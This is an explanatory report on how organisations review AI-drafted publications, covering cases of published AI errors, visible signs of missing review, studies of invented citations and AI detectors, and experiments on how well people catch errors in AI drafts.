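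The publisher had disclosed its use of AI, but this did not prevent the error. It is unclear who, if anyone, reviewed the pictures. An editor could have rejected the cover picture without knowing any biology, and editors normally look at a cover several times before printing. Someone may have approved an earlier cover, as may have happened with the garbled map in the Kentucky school planner, so the error does not prove that nobody looked.

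The other illustrations are probably a bigger problem than the two-headed shrimp. A prawn with the wrong number of legs, or with the markings of a related species, looks fine to most readers and editors. If the publisher replaces only the two-headed picture and sells the books again, those errors will still be in them. A marine biologist would have to compare each picture with photographs or specimens of the species.

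### Who drafted, who checked and what changed

| Publication | Who drafted | Who checked | Who raised or documented the errors | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat Index" supplement | Freelancer, partly with AI | Nobody at the Sun-Times; unclear at King Features | Readers | Sun-Times promised its own oversight and labels for licensed content |
| Australian welfare report | Deloitte, with AI for citations and a case summary | Deloitte, incompletely; the department, for formatting | An academic | Partial refund, staff disciplined, report corrected |
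| Newfoundland and Labrador health plan | Deloitte, with AI for some citations | Unclear | A local newspaper | Suppliers must declare AI use |
| Western Australian merger report | Deloitte, with AI | Unclear | The Guardian, at least in part | Three-month suspension; refund demanded |
| South African AI policy | Communications ministry; AI use likely | Unnamed quality assurance staff | News24 and Article One | Policy withdrawn; staff to face consequences |
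| ENISA threat reports | ENISA, with AI | Unclear | University researchers | Unclear |
| MAHA report | The commission; AI use inferred | Unclear | Journalists | Report replaced |
| *The Future of Truth* | The author, with AI for research | Fact-checker, for claims the author had marked | The New York Times | Corrections in future editions |
| Marine life books | Unclear; AI images disclosed | Unclear | A reader | Books recalled |

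Sign-off is even harder to trace than review. The Australian reports mention a responsible partner without naming that person, and most of the other publications have no public record of who decided the text was ready.

Most of the changes repaired the publication or punished someone. Only the Sun-Times is known to have promised a new review step. Newfoundland and Labrador will learn more about how its suppliers use AI, but somebody in the government still has to read the references. Dismissing or disciplining people may make their colleagues more careful for a while, but it does little if the next team also gets one day to check a 237-page report.

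### Did AI cause the failures or expose old ones?

There is a good case that these were ordinary editing failures. The Sun-Times didn't review King Features' inserts before chatbots existed either, so anyone's errors could have reached print. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the paper had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%. The cut probably matters less than it seems to, because a larger staff would also have followed the paper's practice of not reading the inserts.

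Many errors in the Australian footnotes were also familiar. The footnotes gave the wrong year for one book and credited a Senate report to the wrong committee. People also made up quotations before AI. In 2012, a publisher withdrew Jonah Lehrer's *Imagine* because he had invented quotations from Bob Dylan.

But Lehrer's case was a scandal partly because it was rare. People who write reference lists by hand get years and initials wrong, but they seldom list a book that doesn't exist. Orland made the same point about Rosenbaum, saying that most writers finish a book without any made-up quotations. In Australia, Deloitte investigated and admitted to the Department of Finance that its use of generative AI had produced the inaccurate citations.

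AI drafting also removes an unrecognised check on whether sources exist. A freelancer who chooses summer books without AI has to come across each title somewhere, such as in a catalogue or a bookshop, and a consultant who writes a footnote normally has the article open. When an AI system supplies the title or completes the footnote, no person needs to have seen the source before the review. A publisher's weak review process could go unnoticed for years because drafting without AI prevented some of the errors that the review would have missed.

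The evidence suggests that AI drafting makes invented sources and quotations more likely, and that they reached readers because review was weak or missing. An organisation that returns to its old standard of review may therefore still publish more errors than it used to. For example, a reviewer who finds 80% of errors would miss one in a draft with five errors and four in a draft with 20.

These cases can't show how much likelier errors are with AI because, like the school cases, they include only errors that somebody noticed, so they give no error rate. A fair test would need the same kind of blind comparison used for Odisha's textbooks, here with a random sample of references from one organisation's reports before and after it adopted AI. The Finance Department came close to asking for this in October 2025. According to Media Dragon, it wanted to know what Deloitte had done to make sure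 there weren't similar undetected errors in its other work.

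## Signs in published material that review was missing or failed

Most of the cases so far became public because a reader happened to notice something odd. An auditor can look for such oddities on purpose. A failure signature is a visible sign, in the content or the records, that review was missing or failed. Even an outsider can search for signatures in the content, because this requires only the published material.

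The strength of a sign as evidence that review was missing or failed depends mainly on how easily a reviewer would have noticed it. Anyone reading a page would notice a chatbot's offer of further help, so if one appears in print, probably nobody read the final page carefully. A wrong year in a footnote is much weaker evidence, because a careful reviewer may have checked the facts but not the footnotes.

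| Sign | How to check it | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the content** | | | |
| Leftover chatbot phrase | Search for phrases such as "Here is your" or "If you want, I can" | Someone pasted chatbot output, and probably nobody read the final passage attentively | That the facts are wrong, or that nobody reviewed an earlier version |
| Citation marker such as "oaicite" | Search the text, the links and the page's source code | Someone copied that passage or link from a chatbot | That a chatbot wrote the rest, or that nobody checked the facts |
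| Reference that does not exist | Look for the title in several databases | Nobody looked up this reference properly | That AI invented it |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | Read the cited work | Nobody compared the claim with its source properly | That the claim is false |
| Impossible figure | Redo the sum, or compare the figure with a known total | Nobody checked this figure properly | That AI was involved |
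| Garbled label in an image | Look at the image at full size | Probably nobody who could stop the release looked closely at the final image | That AI drew it, or that nobody approved an earlier image |
| **In the records** | | | |
| Approval within seconds | Compare the time spent with the time needed to read the text | The reviewer did not read the draft in that interval | That they did not read it earlier or on paper |
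| No rejections over months | Count each reviewer's rejections and corrections | Little, unless the drafts contained errors | That the reviewer is careless; the drafts may be good |
| Identical comments | Sort the comments alphabetically | The comments are not evidence that anyone read a particular item | That nobody read it |
| Edit after sign-off | Compare the approved text with the published one | The approval does not cover the published version | That the edit caused an error |
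| No named reviewer | Look for a person's name in the log | The log cannot show who reviewed the item | That nobody did |

### Leftover chatbot text

In May 2026, a Reddit user posted a photo of page 56 of what looks like a school computer science textbook. An offer to "also explain columns, primary keys, or other DBMS terms" interrupts an explanation of databases, and the next line introduces "a clear and simple explanation of a Column". The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT Output Appears to Have Made It Into a School Textbook* attributes both lines to ChatGPT because of their wording. Nobody has identified the publisher.

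The offer reads like the end of one answer and the introduction like the start of another, so somebody probably accepted the offer and pasted both answers into the manuscript. If the photo is genuine, this is about as strong as printed evidence of missing or failed review gets, because a reviewer could have seen that the lines didn't belong without knowing anything about databases. But the text around them was apparently in order, so they aren't evidence of factual errors. An auditor also can't find out who was supposed to read page 56 without the publisher's name.

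Chatbots can also leave stray code in their text. Text copied from ChatGPT may contain "oaicite", which Dataconomy's *Wikipedia releases guide to spot AI written articles* (2025) lists among the most concrete signs of AI use. Since February 2025 it may also contain "turn0search0", according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. In visible text, these markers are as hard to overlook as a chatbot's offer of further help. They can also appear in link addresses, as in the MAHA report. Readers rarely see those addresses, so a reviewer could check every fact on a page and still miss a marker there.

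An auditor can search a whole website for a dozen such strings in an afternoon. Some results will be false positives, such as a lesson about AI that quotes a chatbot.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteers have turned some of these signs into a rule. Deleting an article from the English edition normally takes a seven-day discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported that in August 2025 the editors gave administrators the power to delete certain AI-generated articles immediately. Slashdot's summary of that report lists two grounds. One is a phrase that a chatbot addresses to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a fabricated citation, to either a nonexistent paper or an unrelated one, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

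The rule was originally titled "LLM-generated pages without human review" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots). According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, it covered pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that had presumably not had "reasonable human review". Wikipedia has no log of who reviewed a draft before submission, so administrators had to infer from the text whether anyone had. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that the people who wrote the rule took leftover phrases as a sign that the submitter hadn't even proofread the article.

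Wikipedia's editors limited the speedy deletion rule to the most objective signs. *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by WikiProject AI Cleanup, also describes many habits of style, such as exaggerating a subject's importance. Neither these habits nor a high score from detection software is enough for speedy deletion. That seems right, because people also write inflated prose.

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia community banned adding chatbot-written text, though it still allows AI use for minor copy-editing and translation, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The ban applies even if the contributor has checked every sentence. By October the deletion rule had a new title, "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages".

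A school district that routinely drafts with AI can't copy the ban, but the 2025 rule suits it well. The district can also ask the drafter who reviewed the text, which Wikipedia can't do with thousands of strangers.

Another Wikipedia rule, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, lets editors revert the edits of a user with a history of AI use without reviewing each one. A milder version is useful to auditors. After finding one handout with an invented book, an auditor can reasonably look next at other handouts by the same drafter and the same reviewer, but shouldn't condemn that work unread.

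### How common invented references are

Signs of missing or failed review are easiest to count in scholarly papers, because papers list their references and large databases record which works exist. Several teams have counted references to works that don't exist, and all found steep increases.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conference series. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that seemed to cite papers from the field's archive or the preprint server arXiv, and looked up their titles. It found no good match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked these papers by hand and confirmed that 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) each contained at least one invented reference.

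Nine in ten of the papers that the software flagged had no confirmed invented references. About 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. One automatic mismatch is therefore only a reason for an auditor to look further.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of verified invented citations at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. Expert review doesn't reliably stop them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports invented citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, even though three to five experts reviewed each paper. The experts were probably judging the research and not the reference lists. If so, the problem was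 in the design of the review, and adding another expert with the same instructions wouldn't have helped much.

In medicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit that The Lancet published in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the team's AI-assisted system checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fake ones in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The share of papers with a fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

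In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references and measured the share with no match, without trying to identify individual fakes. That share was stable until late 2022, so they treated the earlier level as the normal rate of misprints and obscure sources and interpreted the later excess as AI inventions. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of medical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references in four archives.

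These results are hard to reconcile with the Lancet audit by Topaz's team. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the audit identified in more than three years. The audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, covered only the archive's open-access part and didn't measure how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology points out. Its count is therefore probably much too low. Zhao's estimate may include some real works missing from the databases.

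Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after checks by peer reviewers, journal editors and the authors themselves.

An invented reference doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. The difference matters little for an audit, since nobody looked up the reference properly in either case.

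### How to check a reference

A faulty reference may describe a work that doesn't exist or give wrong details for a real one, a distinction that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also draws. A reference can also be perfectly accurate and still not support the claim. An auditor therefore asks three questions about each one:

1. Does the work exist?
2. Is it the work that the reference describes?
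3. Does it say what the text claims?

To check whether a cited source exists, the auditor searches for its exact title in a library catalogue or Google Scholar, then on the publisher's site. One failed search doesn't prove the source was invented, because every database has gaps. Denny and colleagues called a reference invented only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of its details were demonstrably false.

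One of their examples was a reference in a 2025 paper to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference volume. No work with that title exists, and no article in that volume starts on page 36. The named author, Andrew Luxton-Reilly, is real and is one of Denny's co-authors.

For the second question, the auditor opens the record and compares the authors, year, journal and page numbers. The same 2025 paper also cited a real title with the wrong year and three wrong authors. Checking that the link opens is not enough. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health and invented 35 of its 176 citations. It gave 33 of these a DOI, a permanent identifier that works like a web link, and 21 of the DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

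Many mismatched references are ordinary mistakes. Of 828 mismatches that Denny and colleagues classified by hand, 229 were correct in the paper but wrong in the database's copy, and another 188 were acceptable variations. Authors also often left out a co-author. An audit report should count these separately from invented references.

The third question takes longest because the auditor has to read the source, but it may also matter most. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of the staff spent a month checking them. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7% of the flagged articles had fake sources, but more than two thirds cited real sources for claims that those sources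 didn't contain. Checking only whether the sources existed would have caught about 12 articles and missed more than 100.

An auditor can save time by asking the drafter or the reviewer for the passage that supports a claim. Wiki Education now does this with flagged contributions and accepts the text if the contributor can quote the relevant paragraph for each claim. Someone who has read the source can usually find the paragraph within a few minutes.

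### Why AI detectors are poor audit tools

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet in general use, and it flagged five (0.10%). A separate test they cite found a similar rate of 0.08%.

It is harder to measure how much AI text the detectors miss. On a set of 1,000 news articles, GPTZero, a rival program, matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Wiki Education says it has no good way to assess what Pangram misses. It also got false alarms from Pangram on bibliographies and outlines, which matters for schools because many worksheets are mostly lists.

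People are generally worse at recognising AI text without detection software. In one 2025 study that Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup cites, readers did no better than chance. In another, expert readers recognised 90% of AI texts and wrongly suspected 3.3% of human ones.

Even a perfect detector would not help an auditor find errors in text that people wrote, and the newspaper study suggests that there are many. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found invented claims in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, so an AI-labelled article was about eight times as likely to contain one. But of every 1,000 articles in the study, Pangram labelled about 52 AI-generated and 909 human-written, and the rest mixed. At those error rates, about 21 of the AI-labelled articles and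 45 of the human-labelled ones would contain invented claims, and an auditor who read only the AI-labelled articles would miss about two thirds of these. The estimate is rough because the 45 is based on only five cases.

A detector can still help an auditor decide what to read first, especially where authors rarely disclose their use of AI, as at American newspapers. Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Small newspapers presumably have fewer editors, so AI drafts may be most common where editors have the least time to review them.

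### Why a clean text does not prove review

The most obvious signs are also the easiest to remove. A drafter can delete a chatbot's first and last lines in seconds without reading anything in between. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden markers. The warning will probably stop some unread drafts, but it may also lead some contributors to clean up their drafts before pasting them. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup asks editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because removing them can hide more serious faults. Most of the text that Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable at first glance.

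Newer models also leave fewer signs. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports that Reinhart, a researcher who has studied how chatbots write, found that some patterns he identified in older versions of ChatGPT have shrunk or disappeared.

Suppose the school district finds chatbot phrases in 12 of its 400 handouts from 2025 and in none from 2026. Its teachers may have started reading the drafts, or the curriculum officer may have switched to a better model. The auditor could check the dates and references in a sample of handouts from each year. If the 2026 handouts have as many wrong dates as the old ones, review has probably not improved. If they have fewer, the auditor still has to compare the drafts with the published versions to see whether the teachers corrected the errors or the new model made fewer of them.

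### Signs in the records

Signs in the review records will probably stay useful for longer, because a better model doesn't change how long a person needs to read a page. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word handout takes two and a half minutes to read. An auditor can export a month of approvals and count those that took less. Some will have an innocent explanation. A teacher might read 20 handouts on paper and approve them all in a minute on Friday afternoon, but then she should have some printouts with corrections. If she has none, and she approves 20 handouts three seconds apart every Friday, she is probably approving them without reading them.

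A long run without rejections is harder to interpret. Many reviewers correct a draft instead of sending it back, so the auditor should count corrections too. If one draft in 50 needs a change and the reviewer catches every error, the chance that 300 drafts in a row go through unchanged is only about 0.2%. Either the drafts are much better than that, or the reviewer is missing errors. The auditor can find out which by checking a sample of the 300 drafts.

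Identical comments, such as "Checked, looks good" on every handout, may come from a template or from habit. A comment that mentions a specific detail, such as the date of an eruption, is much better evidence that someone read the draft. If the reviewer is listed only as a shared account, such as "Editorial team", the auditor has no named person to interview.

Staff who learn that the auditor is timing reviews can leave a draft open for five minutes before approving it, which is another reason to use records from before the audit. Comparing those records with the content also helps. If a teacher approved a handout after six seconds and its reading list includes an invented book, she didn't read it in that time. If she spent forty minutes on it and left detailed comments, she was evidently working hard, and the district should find out whether anyone had told her to look up the books.

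## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

An auditor can learn from the records how long a teacher spent on a handout, but not what share of its errors she found. Researchers measure this by giving people material with known errors and counting how many they catch. Most of these experiments used medical images or single recommendations, so their results apply only loosely to a handout or a report.

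### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example when a teacher approves a handout with the wrong eruption date. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a missing safety warning.

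*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of how wrong AI suggestions affect accuracy from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions presumably raised the first figure in each pair, so wrong suggestions probably reduced accuracy by less than these differences when compared with working without AI.

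Other experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They were right to change 29 times and wrong 38 times, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%.

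The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions. Experts showing automation bias in 7% of cases therefore doesn't mean that they catch 93% of errors.

Motivation and expertise also seem to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, though the radiologists are an important exception.

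The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A teacher may therefore catch fewer errors if her review software lets her approve a handout with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it.

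### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

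In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had become more inclined to call a cell non-cancerous. Inattention also seems to contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on a search task and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

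The effect may well apply to AI drafts, though none of the low-prevalence experiments described here tested people on prose. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, so a doctor who checks a note sentence by sentence is looking for something rare. But reading a text is somewhat different from sorting cells. A teacher can guess that dates, quotations and book titles are riskier than the sentence explaining what lava is, and can spend her time on those.

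If the effect does apply, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when the AI model is better, but fewer errors may get through. At the rates from the original experiment, people checking 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 targets if half the images contained one, and 30 of 100 targets if 1% did. An organisation that switches to a better model therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch the same share of errors as before.

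### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half (373) had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it the instructions and the files.

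They assigned the consultants at random to three groups:

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, and they finished sooner. They were highly educated, they were doing a familiar kind of work, and their results could affect their bonuses, so their mistakes are hard to blame on indifference, which might explain some crowd workers' results. The group given an overview of prompt writing did worst, although its difference from the other AI group was only marginally significant. Training in prompt writing evidently doesn't teach staff to check the answers.

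The coherence scores are probably the most useful result for an auditor. The graders didn't know which brand was correct and judged only how clear and persuasive the reasoning was. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI got higher scores. A manager who reads the recommendations without checking the spreadsheet and interview notes may well prefer a wrong one.

However, the consultants were writing their own recommendations with an AI tool, and no second person reviewed a finished draft. The correctness scores don't show how many consultants accepted GPT-4's answer without reading the interviews, read them and were persuaded anyway, or went wrong for other reasons. Because each person gave only one answer, scored right or wrong, the experiment also doesn't measure the share of errors people catch.

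The 19-point difference isn't typical of AI's effect on office work, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. The other consultants worked on a product launch, which suited the model, and those with AI got quality scores about 30% higher than those without. The two assignments looked about equally hard to the consultants. A curriculum officer likewise can't easily predict which handout the AI system will get wrong.

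### Experts checking AI ratings

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, came closer to testing review itself. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each criterion, said how far they agreed and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors met their standards for analysis. The instructions warned participants that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them.

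The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues emphasise a more favourable measure, the 77% chance that the experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score. They conclude that experts use the system critically. That is fair, but the 44% matters more to an auditor, because a reviewer who slightly doubts an error and approves it anyway has still let it through.

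The conditions were also quite favourable for catching errors. The planted errors were large, made up about a quarter of the scores analysed, and could be checked against the video. The experts had already watched and scored each video themselves, whereas a teacher checking a stack of handouts has rarely done the equivalent work first. However, a score for pacing is partly a matter of taste, so experts may let a doubtful score pass more readily than a wrong date. When the researchers left the AI scores unaltered, seeing them brought the experts' scores closer to the reference scores. AI help can therefore improve people's work on average even when they miss more than half of its errors.

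In the simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology trainees received written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. Those further into their training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The size of this difference is very uncertain with only 20 participants, but its direction fits the finding that the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

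### Tutors who approved three drafts in four

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in mathematics lessons at five British secondary schools between May and June 2025. When a pupil got a question wrong, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages to help. One of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each message before the pupil saw it. The software logged every decision.

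LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes messages with only one or two characters edited, mostly to remove an emoji. Most of the other edits had little to do with accuracy. The most common reason was pacing (44.3% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone.

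The LearnLM Team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, the model asked a pupil about the wrong highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected it. But the team looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved, so the count leaves out any errors in those. If tutors noticed only half of the errors, the true total would be about ten.

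Pupils with supervised AI help solved 66.2% of first questions on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone, although the difference could plausibly be zero. This is some reassurance, because the pupils would probably have done worse if the approved messages had often been badly wrong. But a few wrong messages among thousands would hardly affect the average.

#### What an approval rate can't tell an auditor

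Like a long run without rejections, a high approval rate fits both good drafts and weak review. Suppose two teachers each review 1,000 handouts, no handout has more than one error, and the teachers change a handout only when they find one:

| | Good drafts, careful teacher | Poor drafts, careless teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Handouts with an error | 20 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 20% |
| Handouts changed | 20 | 20 |
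| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Escaped errors | 0 | 80 |

An auditor who knows only the number of corrections can't work out how many errors the drafts contained or what share of them reviewers caught, because the number of corrections is the product of the two.

A low approval rate doesn't prove careful review, because reviewers may reject a draft for reasons other than errors. A doctor might discard one because it is too long, for example, without noticing that the dose in it is wrong. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other trials edited nearly every draft they used, and that the drafts were generally longer than the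 clinicians' own replies.

### Teachers checking lesson materials

In the Indian state of Karnataka, curators review AI-drafted lesson plans before teachers use them. Most of the curators are experienced teachers or student educators. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2025) report in *Shiksha Copilot* that the curators rated 96.13% of 7,744 sections of the English-language plans as suitable for the classroom. They wanted minor changes to 3.53% and rejected 0.34% for technical faults such as incomplete text. These are the curators' own ratings, so they have the same weakness as the tutors' approvals.

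Before writing a lesson plan, the system drafted a list of learning objectives, which the curators often had to rewrite extensively. The objectives for a lesson on the reflection of light, for example, left out image formation and the types of mirror. Once the objectives were right, the plans needed little editing. Checking an outline first may be a good way to catch omissions in general, because a missing topic is easier to notice in a ten-line list than in a finished chapter.

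Teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) described problems that were mostly mismatches with the curriculum. One teacher generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal restricted ChatGPT use after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed book. Another teacher warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague who doesn't know the subject would pass the errors on to pupils.

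The teachers could only describe errors that somebody had noticed, so the interviews don't give a detection rate. They do suggest that a science teacher without the textbook would miss explanations that are correct but far too advanced for the pupils' exam, because general knowledge isn't enough to catch this kind of error.

### What improves checking

#### Telling reviewers how common errors are

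The students who missed half of the cancerous cells did so even though the researchers had told them before each block of images how common those cells would be. The information may have helped somewhat, but the study had no uninformed group for comparison. The experts in the video study also missed more than half of the planted errors after being warned that the assistant could be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* studies how the error rate affects checking effort, but its 2026 experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people.

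Telling reviewers that AI wrote a draft may make them harsher without making them more accurate. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated.

#### Giving feedback on known errors

Practice on frequent errors, with feedback, has better support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That method inserted short bursts of images with frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms.

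Epping and colleagues found something similar with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. Only 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. A third of the images each person saw were test cases with known answers, on which they received feedback. When half of the test cases were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but again raised more false alarms. In a school, a false alarm might mean that a teacher spends five minutes confirming a correct date, which is worth the time if the errors she catches could hurt someone.

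A school could give its reviewers a short practice set of handouts with frequent errors, then go through the answers with them. Nobody in these studies tried this with text, so the school would need to test whether it works. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

#### Showing explanations or sources

Explanations can make people trust an AI system's answer more even when the answer is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, but only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also finds no consistent benefit from explanations and reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder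 to verify.

For a handout, this suggests that a link to the exact textbook page would be more useful than an AI-written explanation of why the eruption date is right. The teacher can check the date against the page in seconds, while the explanation may make a wrong date more persuasive. This is an inference, because the studies tested explanations and not links to sources in a draft.

#### Deciding before seeing the draft

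*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people rely less on an AI system if they make their own decision before seeing the system's decision. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. This isn't a complete remedy. The experts who estimated tumour cells gave their own estimate first, and wrong advice still changed their minds 38 times. The teachers in the video study had also scored every video before they saw the AI scores.

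Before reading the AI's draft of a handout on volcanoes, a reviewer could spend two minutes listing what it must contain, and then compare the list with the draft. This would probably help most with omissions, and it wouldn't defeat the purpose of the draft, as writing a whole handout first would.

#### Adding a second reviewer

In Wolfe's experiments, pairs of people who searched images together were no better at finding rare targets than people who searched alone. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven people usually reduced misses, but when only 10% of cells were cancerous, the vote missed more than a single person did. The vote does worse when each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to see it, because most of the seven will then usually miss it and outvote anyone who noticed.

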